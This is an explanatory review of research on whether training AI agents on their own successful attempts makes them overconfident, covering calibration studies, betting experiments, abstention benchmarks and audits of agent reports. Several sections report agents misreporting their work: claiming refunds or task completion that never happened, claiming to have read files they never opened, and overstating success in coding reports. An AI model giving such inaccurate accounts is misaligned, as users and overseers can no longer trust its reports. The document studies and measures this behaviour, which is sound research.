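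Kang and colleagues tested this by training models to predict whether an answer was correct. For familiar questions, the training examples included equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For unfamiliar questions, they included only right answers, as they would after filtering for success. As test questions became less familiar, the models increasingly predicted that answers were correct, whether or not they were. When the unfamiliar examples included only wrong answers, the models increasingly predicted that answers were wrong. These models were separate predictors rather than agents judging their own work, but the results show that training on only right answers to unfamiliar questions can make a model overconfident about such questions.

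Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that filtering alone did little harm. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on two sets of 800 correct solutions to mathematics problems. The model wrote one set unaided and the other with a correct solution in its prompt. On a sample of harder problems, seeing the solution cut words such as "wait" and "maybe" from about 183 per answer to 9.

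| Training data | Score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.8% |
| Correct solutions written unaided | 51.0% |
| Correct solutions written with the answer in view | 20.2% |

Both sets had passed the same kind of filter, so the large drop came from how the model wrote the second set. The solutions written with the answer in view were also much shorter, about 2,000 tokens compared with 12,000, so fewer expressions of doubt may not be the only cause. But when the researchers penalised words of doubt during reinforcement learning, without showing the model any solutions, performance also fell, though by less.

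A model can also lose useful doubt without hidden information. In a study of how models express uncertainty, Kim and colleagues instructed five models to reason without voicing doubt and trained each on 800 of its own correct solutions. All five then scored lower on the same competition, with the strongest falling from 80% to 43%. This shows that confident-looking successes can be bad training data. It doesn't show that the models came to expect success, because the experiments measured accuracy and not forecasts of success.

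Filtering for success can also make an agent too cautious. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose later. A player who starts with a diamond wins if both later choices are also diamonds, and otherwise loses. Among random players who win, two-thirds started with a heart, because most of those who started with a diamond later chose a heart and lost. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, although it would win every time it started with a diamond. It acts as if it will later play as badly as the random players did. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of imitating wins remove this problem in games where nothing is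 hidden.

### What removes the delusion

Douglas and colleagues tested self-delusion with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings never change and five are random in each game. The experts in the training data know all 15, so they flip only the switches that need flipping and open the lock. A small model trained on these games can learn the ten fixed settings but has to guess the rest. After flipping the last few switches, it predicts that the lock will open, because the lock always opened for the experts.

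The researchers measured the gap between the model's predicted chance of opening the lock and the true chance, using a score for which 0 is perfect. Being certain of something that has a one-in-four chance of happening scores 1.39. The model scored 1.39 after learning from experts and 0.18 after further training on its own games. It still opened the lock about as often, 17% of the time compared with 16% before, so the further training mainly improved its forecasts.

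The researchers used all the model's games for the further training and labelled those that ended with the lock still closed as failures. If they had kept only the successes, every game in the second dataset would again have ended with an open lock. In the box game, a frog appears in half of the model's own attempts, so training on all of them teaches it the correct chance of ½. Training on only the successes leaves the prediction at 1. Training on the model's own behaviour therefore corrects the delusion only if the data also show when that behaviour fails.

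Informative observations also reduce the error. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) explains that the error is large when the expert's actions reveal more about the hidden fact than the environment does, and small when the environment reveals more. Its example is a self-driving car trained on drivers who slow down when the forecast warns of ice. A car without the forecast could infer from its own high speed that there is no ice. If it could see the ice or detect its wheels slipping, its speed would matter much less as evidence.

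They tested this on the five-armed slot machine and three simulated control tasks. In one, the agent had to land a spacecraft without knowing whether the controls for its left and right engines had been swapped. Ordinary imitators did much worse than imitators told the hidden fact. The researchers had made the environments noisy so that the expert's actions would be the better clue to that fact, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

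Two methods largely solved the problem. In DAgger, the expert says what it would do in each situation the imitator reaches. The other method used the agent's own exploration to learn to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds. The agent's actions during exploration could not depend on a fact it didn't know, so they could not become false evidence about that fact. This method matched DAgger on two of the three control tasks and came close on the third.

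More of the same demonstrations usually won't remove the bias. Ortega and colleagues point out that it remains however large the model or dataset is, because the records don't include the reasons for the expert's actions. Vuorio and colleagues prove an exception, but it requires demonstrations that never end, each of which keeps trying every action in every situation.

Rewarding outcomes discourages guessing only if the agent has an alternative that earns more reward on average. Kang and colleagues trained models with a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also earned −3, but increasingly declined when doing so earned 0.

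### Do language models trust their own answers too much?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a related bias in ordinary language models. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again, sometimes with advice, and with its first answer either shown or hidden. Showing the answer added no evidence about the city, but raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. Without advice, the model never changed its answer when that answer was shown, and its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on average when the answer was hidden.

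The researchers attribute this to a drive to stay consistent with earlier choices, though it resembles self-delusion. They didn't test whether imitation caused it. The model also overreacted to disagreement, which self-delusion does not predict. When its first answer was hidden, advice against that answer changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' theorem would justify.

The bias was much weaker when the model could easily check the answer. The researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong answer as if the model had given it. The model switched answers in about 75% of cases, averaged over trials with supporting advice, opposing advice and no advice.

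### Agents that can check their work

A coding agent can run tests, and an agent using a database can read query results. Suppose a coding agent guesses between two fixes, then runs a test that all correct fixes and 20% of wrong ones pass. If the agent is correctly 50% confident in its guess beforehand, a pass should raise its confidence to 83%. A deluded agent that starts at 95% will reach 99%. If the test fails, both should conclude that the fix is wrong. Self-delusion therefore does the most harm when checks are weak or the agent doesn't run them.

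If tested attempts succeed more often, filtering for success makes testing more common in the training data. But every remaining attempt succeeded, whether or not it was tested. A model trained on this data will therefore test more often than before, but it cannot learn from the data that skipping the test is risky.

The agents in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had the chance to check their progress, but this did not protect them from failure. The researchers trained them with *self-distillation*, in which one copy of a model receives extra information, such as instructions for solving the task, and another copy learns to match its predictions without that information. In one example, the informed copy fetched a list of music recommendations, counted the artists and submitted the most frequent one. The trained agent, working without the instructions,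 fetched playlists instead and declared the task complete before it had counted anything. It then submitted a variable that it had never assigned a value. In the worst case, agents trained this way performed worse than the original model.

This agent acted as if it had information it had never seen, as the theory predicts. But self-distillation trains a model to match an informed teacher at every token, which probably teaches much more unwarranted confidence than filtering an uninformed agent's own attempts would.

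Hidden information does not always cause harm, even in self-distillation. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports success in training agents when the informed and uninformed versions learn together. In a review of the method's results on mathematics, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) find that it matched or beat reinforcement learning in the study that introduced it, but that later work measured drops of up to 17% in models that reason at length. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the method can make a student less certain about its next step, because a student that cannot see the solution learns an average of what its teacher might do.

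Su and colleagues got better results by using the extra information differently. When an agent failed most of its attempts at a task, they added a short instruction to its prompt, let it try again, and trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the new attempts, both successful and failed. The instruction stayed in the prompt during training, so the agent never had to imitate decisions whose reasons it couldn't see. At test time the agents were given no instructions, and their average scores were 7% to 58% higher than those of agents trained with reinforcement learning alone.

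## How well do current agents predict their own failure?

Current agents overestimate how often they will succeed, as we would expect of agents that take their own actions as evidence of success. Researchers have measured this by asking agents for a probability of success, offering them bets on their own work, and comparing their final reports with what they did. These studies compare finished models, mostly commercial ones whose developers mix several kinds of training and disclose few details. The results therefore show how overconfident agents are, but not whether training on successes caused this.

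### Forecasts before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark whose tasks require changes to about four files on average. One agent attempted each task, and separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed. The first estimator saw only the task and the existing code. The second read the record of the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. The third reviewed the finished patch. The estimators could read files but not change or run anything, so the third could not test the patch.

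The table gives each model's average estimate, with its AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three-quarters of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
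| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

After attempting the tasks, all three models estimated that they had succeeded at least twice as often as they actually had. Across all models and methods, the estimated chance of success was 70% or higher for 62% of failed attempts, but below 30% for only 11% of successful ones.

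The models estimated their chance of success before and after the work, and their Brier scores were between 0.33 and 0.77. All were worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% for every attempt.

Asking a second model for its prediction wouldn't have helped much. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

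Favouring their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence either. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's patches 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. Both models favoured the patches from the model that succeeded more often on the full set of tasks, but both gave estimates that were much too high.

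### Doubt that arrives too evenly

If an agent's confidence fell when an attempt was going wrong, a developer could use the drop to stop the attempt early or call in a person. In this experiment, Claude's confidence fell between the first and last checks during the work in 97% of attempts, and GPT's fell in 71%. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet".

But the estimates fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. Claude's fell by 46 percentage points on successes and 38 on failures. At the last check its average estimate was 17%, below its true success rate, so a rule that stopped attempts with low estimates would have ended many that were going to succeed. Gemini was a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on.

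Claude's average then jumped from 17% near the end of the work to 61% for the finished patch. The reviewer saw the patch without the record of how the agent had arrived at it, and a tidy patch doesn't show how confused the agent was while writing it. That may explain the jump, though the experiment didn't test it.

Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews did, although the reviewers had more information. In one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the first estimator gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. The reviewer saw a plausible patch and gave it 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts from what makes the task hard.

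This difference is uncertain. With 100 tasks and only 22 to 35 successes per model, the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. No single comparison is statistically significant. All three models differed in the same direction, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time even if there were no real difference.

### Asking for bugs

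The reviewers did better when the prompt told them to search for bugs before giving an estimate. In another task where the patch failed, an ordinary reviewer gave the one-line change an 85% chance of success. A reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

Lower estimates of success will look better calibrated whenever most attempts fail, even if the reviewer has noticed nothing new. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the prompt lowered estimates on successes and on failures. For GPT, it lowered them by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the model became less confident without getting better at spotting bad patches. The drops were 8 and 16 points for Claude and 5 and 18 for Gemini, which suggests that these models found some real faults, though neither difference is statistically significant.

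A standard correction, fitted using known outcomes, reduced the gap between GPT's confidence and its success rate more than the bug-finding prompt did. The average gap was 0.42 with ordinary reviews, 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt, and 0.01 when the correction was applied to the ordinary estimates.

### When failure costs money

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether overconfidence leads to bad decisions. They first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, without attempting them. They warned the models that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell easy problems from hard ones better than chance.

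The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. The model could decline a contract at no cost, or accept it and write a Python function, gaining $1 if the function was correct and losing $1 if it was not. Half the tasks were within the model's ability and half were beyond it. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that perfectly predicted its own success would average 50 cents per offer. The researchers kept earlier contracts and their results in the model's context and instructed it to learn from them.

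Some models learned to be more careful. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Even after repeatedly seeing its own failures, every model still expected to succeed on more than half of the tasks.

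The models that improved did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts. Their ability to tell which tasks they could do improved only slightly. Greater caution can raise profits even if that ability doesn't improve. Suppose a model earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, and it can do 50 of 100 tasks, including 30 of the 50 it rates highest. If it accepts all 100 contracts, it breaks even. If it accepts only the top 50, it earns $30 and loses $20, for a profit of $10.

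### Sensible decisions from bad estimates

The models' choices were consistent with their stated estimates. If an agent cares only about average profit, it should accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. If it dislikes losses more than it values gains, it should require a higher chance. Either way, the agent has a cut-off, which may depend on its profit so far. Barkan and colleagues found that a single cut-off at each level of profit predicted nearly all of each model's decisions.

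The researchers also calculated each model's attitude to risk from the cut-offs. All the models were risk-averse, meaning they required better than even odds. A cut-off of 70%, for example, implies that losing $1 matters about 2.3 times as much as gaining $1, because 0.7 × 1 = 0.3 × 2.33.

The decision rule was therefore reasonable, but the success estimates used in it were inaccurate. A model that gives an 80% chance of success on tasks it completes half the time will accept all of them under a 70% cut-off and break even. With accurate estimates, it would decline them under the same rule.

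The evidence for this has two weaknesses. First, each model gave its estimate and then its decision in the same short reply, so the decision may have followed from the number it had just written. Second, each model's choices were reported to fit a utility function (a measure of how much the agent values each amount of money) that rises with profit, but any cut-off strictly between 0% and 100% implies such a function, so this test could hardly have failed.

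If the result holds more widely, correcting an agent's estimates would do much to correct its decisions. But the result may not hold when the agent has to decide for itself to stop. Chen and colleagues tested an agent on impossible terminal tasks without offering it a simple choice between accepting and declining. The agent often identified the obstacle but still responded wrongly.

### Confidence that grows with the work

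Barkan and colleagues also tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that take many steps to solve. Each model gave a new estimate after every action, for up to 70 actions, and another after submitting its solution. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

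Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first action. The Sonnet models improved at first and then got worse. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, so the gap between the two widened early, then narrowed as confidence on the failed tasks caught up. Several Sonnet models regained some of that gap when asked to reflect on the solution they had submitted.

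In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, confidence fell during the work. A separate agent read the record in that study, whereas in this experiment the agent judged its own attempt while making it. An agent that treats its own actions as evidence of success should grow more confident as those actions accumulate, as the Sonnet models did. But the two studies also used different models, tasks and prompts, and GPT-4o's confidence fell, so this is only a possible explanation for the difference.

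### Reports of success

Outside experiments, agents rarely state a probability of success. They finish with a message about what they have done, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies *false success*, in which an agent reports that a task is complete but the state of the environment shows it isn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer it has issued a refund when the database has no record of one.

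Advani examined 9,876 customer-service conversations by agents built on eight models. The agents failed in 1,730 of them and falsely reported success in 616 of those, or 36%. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. Advani classified the agents' closing messages by searching for set phrases, and the results matched human labels in 91.5% of the 200 cases checked.

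False successes made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% of those in telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently. An agent may be less likely to claim success falsely when the user can check the outcome, but Advani had only one such set of tasks, with 15 false successes.

In a second dataset, AppWorld, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so there is no need to interpret their messages. Agents recorded "success" in 76% of the failed attempts that have such a record. This figure covers older models, such as GPT-4o, and leaves out 3,120 attempts in which the agent recorded nothing, so it probably overstates how often agents claim success after failing.

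Advani also tested how well five language models could judge whether the customer-service agents had succeeded. None reached an AUROC above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, even when given the full specification of the task. The models tended to rate attempts as successful when the closing message was confident. Some developers use a model's judgement to choose which attempts to keep for success-only training. If confident wording misleads the judge, the training data will contain failed attempts that end with a claim of success, and an agent trained on them could learn to make such claims.

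### Claims about work that never happened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured a different fault, *overclaiming*, in which an agent's final response reports work that its own record shows it did not do. An agent that says it read every file after opening half of them is overclaiming, even if its conclusions are correct. If an agent runs a weak test that passes and then reports that a broken program works, it has produced a false success without overclaiming.

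The researchers asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection fitted within the commercial models' context limits. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it, yet the agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 reviews (67.9%). In 53% of these incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have read everything, in 27% it didn't mention the gap, and in 20% it admitted the gap.

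Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

An agent can overclaim without making a bad forecast. The record of which files it opened is already in its context, so it has nothing to predict. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, but they did not test this. They note that OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims in o3 by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading accounts of 94% of their incomplete reviews.

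### How much a report is worth

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on long programming projects. Each project has 5 to 15 steps, each building on code the agent wrote earlier. Opus 5.5 had the best result, completing every step in 18.5% of its attempts. Agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

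Across the models, agents reported steps as complete, with no shortcomings mentioned, for 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of the steps that failed. If half of all steps pass, such a report raises the chance that a step passed from 50% to only 58% (0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.52) = 0.58). Treated as a two-level forecast, with ties counted as half, the reports have an AUROC of about 0.6. This is close to the AUROC of the predictions that GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 made before starting work in the study by Kaddour and colleagues.

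Agents' admissions of failure may be more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the record contradicted none of the 21 final reports that admitted failure or partial completion. All nine reports that the record did not support had claimed success. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its final program produced the required output on both test cases, although it had run only earlier versions of the file.

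Agents make similar claims in everyday work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Some of those claims may have been true, because the count included statements that went beyond the evidence in the record.

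A separate analysis covered 339 claims that users had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated the task's success. Resolving such a problem took the user an average of 4.3 more messages. The sample excludes false claims that users never noticed.

### Does the problem fade as models improve?

More capable models are not consistently better at predicting their own failure. On the short Python problems in the study by Barkan and colleagues, each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before, but the Llama and GPT models showed no trend. In the contract experiment, more capable models generally learned more from failure, yet Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. On the long tasks, only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident as it worked. Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration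 in recent models but no consistent improvement in discrimination.

An agent's overconfidence can also shrink without the agent getting any better at predicting its own failure. If an agent always says it is 90% likely to succeed, it is overconfident by 60 points when it succeeds at 30% of its tasks, but by only 10 points when it succeeds at 80%. The gap would widen again if the agent were given harder tasks.

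The file reviews show something similar. The table covers six of the models Smyth and colleagues tested, with 100 reviews per model. A report counted as misleading if it falsely claimed the review was complete or didn't mention that it was incomplete.

| Model | Reviews that opened every file | Misleading reports, out of all reviews | Misleading reports, out of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
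| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 40% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 56% | 95% |

Within each family, the model that finished the most reviews misled users much less often overall than the model that finished the fewest. Much of that difference arose because it left fewer reviews unfinished. Sol, for example, finished nearly twice as many reviews as Luna but was almost as likely to mislead users when it had not finished. In another experiment with the same six models, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents led to more complete reviews, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%.

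### Would a very capable agent correct itself?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether overconfidence will matter in much more powerful systems. Some call it a neglected danger. They expect early powerful AI to help design its successors and the safeguards for them. If that AI wrongly believed the safeguards would work, it could cause a disaster without any harmful intent. Tools that look for deception inside a model might miss the problem, because the model would not be deceiving anyone. One suggested cause of overconfidence is training that reinforces every action in a successful attempt, whether or not it helped, which could teach a model that its actions are always right.

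Critics reply that any system capable of causing such a disaster would have learned from many mistakes along the way. General overconfidence is easy to notice from a record of forecasts and outcomes, and a system can easily correct it by lowering all its estimates. It would also lead the system to waste effort on plans that fail, making it a poor researcher.

The other side answers that many successful people are badly calibrated and that developers don't always make easy fixes. A system can also correct itself only where it finds out whether it was right, and nobody may learn whether a new safeguard works until it is too late. The critics accept that a capable system might predict poorly where feedback is scarce, but they don't regard this as general overconfidence. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether caution learned on tasks with quick feedback would carry over to tasks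 without it.

Experiments on current models give each side some support. The contracts gave the models quick feedback, and several became more cautious, but all remained somewhat overconfident. The correction that Kaddour and colleagues fitted to GPT's estimates shows that an average bias is easy to remove once outcomes are known. The correction lowers GPT's confidence without changing how it ranks attempts, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Training may improve that ranking too, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports.

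A correction like this also depends on new tasks being similar to the old ones. Suppose an agent predicts a 73% chance of success on tasks where it succeeds 35% of the time, and a developer adjusts its 73% forecasts to 35%. If the agent still predicts 73% on new tasks where it succeeds 5% of the time, the adjusted forecast will be seven times too high.

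## Is training on successes the cause of the overconfidence?

Training only on successes makes some models more overconfident, but no known experiment separates the effect of removing failures from the effect of further training. Some researchers have compared the success rates of agents trained with and without failures. Others have measured confidence before and after training on successes, but without comparing against a model trained on unfiltered data. The evidence is stronger for other causes, especially rewards that give no credit for declining to answer.

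### What a clean test would need

A clean test would start with one model and have it attempt the same tasks many times. Researchers would then train three copies of that model:

- a *filtered* copy, on successful attempts only
- an *unfiltered* copy, on successes and failures, with nothing to show which is which
- a *labelled* copy, on successes and failures, each followed by its outcome

Each copy of the model should get the same number of examples from each task. Otherwise, the copy trained only on successes would have less training data and fewer hard tasks, and either difference could change its confidence. Tasks the model never solves would need a separate test because they supply no successes.

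The researchers would measure calibration, discrimination and stopping in the original model and all three copies. If the filtered and unfiltered copies became equally overconfident, the cause would be further training, not the filter. If only the filtered copy became overconfident, the filter would be the likely cause.

The labelled copy matters because unfiltered data can also mislead an agent. Agents often report success after failing, as Advani found in customer-service conversations, so an unfiltered copy could learn to make the same false claims. With labels, it would learn which claims were false.

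### Comparisons of success rates

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained one web-browsing agent on 2,322 successful trajectories and another on all 2,999, including the failures. The agent trained only on successes completed 41.5% of tasks on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and the other completed 37.0%. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) made a similar comparison for command-line agents. On its harder set of tasks, filtering cut the data from 7,100 records to 3,500 and raised the score from 53.2% to 55.4%. Filtering made almost no difference on the other set.

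These results help explain why developers filter trajectories, but a success rate doesn't show whether an agent has become worse at predicting failure. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) warns that filtering can remove the failed installations and dead ends that agents could learn from to diagnose problems.

*DataTrace* (2026), a test of agents that look for the causes of data errors, proposes a better-controlled comparison that would keep the base model and training method fixed and vary only how the trajectories are selected. The researchers had not yet run it, and they planned to measure success and the use of evidence but not confidence.

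The study found that filtering by outcome keeps some attempts in which the agent took a shortcut to the right answer without grounding it in evidence. These made up 5.0% of all attempts by GPT-4o mini, 16.7% by GPT-5 mini and 26.7% by GPT-5. Training on such attempts could teach an agent to answer without checking, and the problem may grow as the models that supply the data improve.

### Confidence before and after training on successes

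Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) came closest to a clean test in *EpiCaR*. They trained each of six models for three rounds on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, using a form of expert iteration called STaR. To measure confidence, they asked each model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". They also trained a second version of each model to answer this question about both its correct and incorrect solutions.

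| Model | Calibration error before | After successes only | With labelled failures | AUROC before | After successes only | With labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
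| Qwen3 4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

These results give limited support to Yeom and colleagues' conclusion that training only on successes makes models overconfident. Calibration became much worse in only one model, Qwen3 4B, and changed by at most 0.023 in the others. Discrimination improved in four of the six models. The Llama results are also a weak test, because training changed those models' accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Training that barely changes what a model can do may not change its confidence much either.

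Qwen3 4B probably became more confident in general without becoming worse at judging its answers. On GSM8K, an easier set of mathematics problems, its calibration error fell from 0.364 to 0.099. It had answered 85% of those problems correctly before training, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.15 of the original error, and most of it must have come from underconfidence. A general rise in confidence would correct this on easy problems and cause overconfidence on hard ones. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, rose on both sets.

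Results were worse on programming problems, where AUROC fell in both models tested, from 0.551 to 0.523 in Llama 3 8B and from 0.622 to 0.577 in Qwen3 8B.

Adding labelled failures gave all six models a higher AUROC on the mathematics problems than training on successes alone. But the models trained with failures also had more training examples and practised the same yes-or-no question used to measure their confidence. The gain may have come partly from that practice. The experiment also had no unfiltered version and did not test whether models would stop.

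*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) also found that training a model on its own output changed its overall confidence more than its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Over five rounds, accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.7% and AUROC, which measures that ability, went from 0.711 to 0.704, while average confidence rose to about 5 percentage points above accuracy. The *temperature* in the title is a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. The experiment tested self-training in general, so it can't show what filtering for successes adds.

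If training mainly shifts an agent's overall level of confidence, developers can correct the shift afterwards. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that calibrating after several rounds of self-improvement worked better than calibrating before or between them, which suggests that later rounds partly undo earlier calibration.

### What fine-tuning learns from a filtered set

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning should make models well calibrated and that reinforcement learning should make them overconfident. Suppose a model must judge a type of answer that is right 70% of the time. In supervised fine-tuning, its average loss is smallest when it gives "correct" a probability of 70%. If reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for each right verdict, a model that says "correct" with probability *q* earns 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) on average. This is highest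 when *q* is 1, so the model does best by always saying "correct".

Researchers trained Qwen3 4B in three ways on the same questions. Supervised fine-tuning cut its average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO lowered the error only to 0.135, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered it to 0.117. Neither GRPO nor DPO made calibration worse on average, but the original model had already been through reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair poor calibration, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the poor calibration.

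The supervised version learned from its own correct solutions to mathematics and trivia questions, but its training data also included right and wrong answers labelled as such, so its results don't rule out success-only training as a cause of overconfidence. With only right answers, the label would always have been "correct", and the loss would have been smallest at 100% confidence. Fine-tuning matches the frequencies in its data, and filtering changes those frequencies, which is a good reason to expect filtering to cause overconfidence, at least when the kept attempts include the agent's judgements of its own work.

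### Abstention at each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to give a definite answer when a question has none. It used more than 35,000 such questions. Some had false premises, and others lacked necessary facts, such as a question that asked for a dog's dose of medicine without giving the dog's weight. The study followed one family of models, Tülu 3, from its base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

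Supervised fine-tuning and DPO generally made the models better at abstaining, but abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. The final stage, reinforcement learning, reduced abstention. Each stage changed both the method and the data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two caused the changes in abstention.

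Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Both had learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, so this kind of drop can happen without reinforcement learning. But the comparison didn't include models trained on the same reasoning with a different filter, so we can't tell whether the filtering caused the drop.

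The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working and then gave a definite answer anyway. A model can therefore become less likely to abstain while still expressing doubt. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell.

### When declining earns nothing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, give the most direct evidence that rewards can make a model less willing to decline. They used reinforcement learning to train four models on about 40,000 solvable mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined only 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. The other three models also declined less often, even though the prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when they didn't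 know the answer.

This was reinforcement learning on solvable tasks, not rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A success filter would also discard every "I don't know" given to a solvable problem, so it should push a model in the same direction, though perhaps not as far.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

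| Test | Solvable problems only | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
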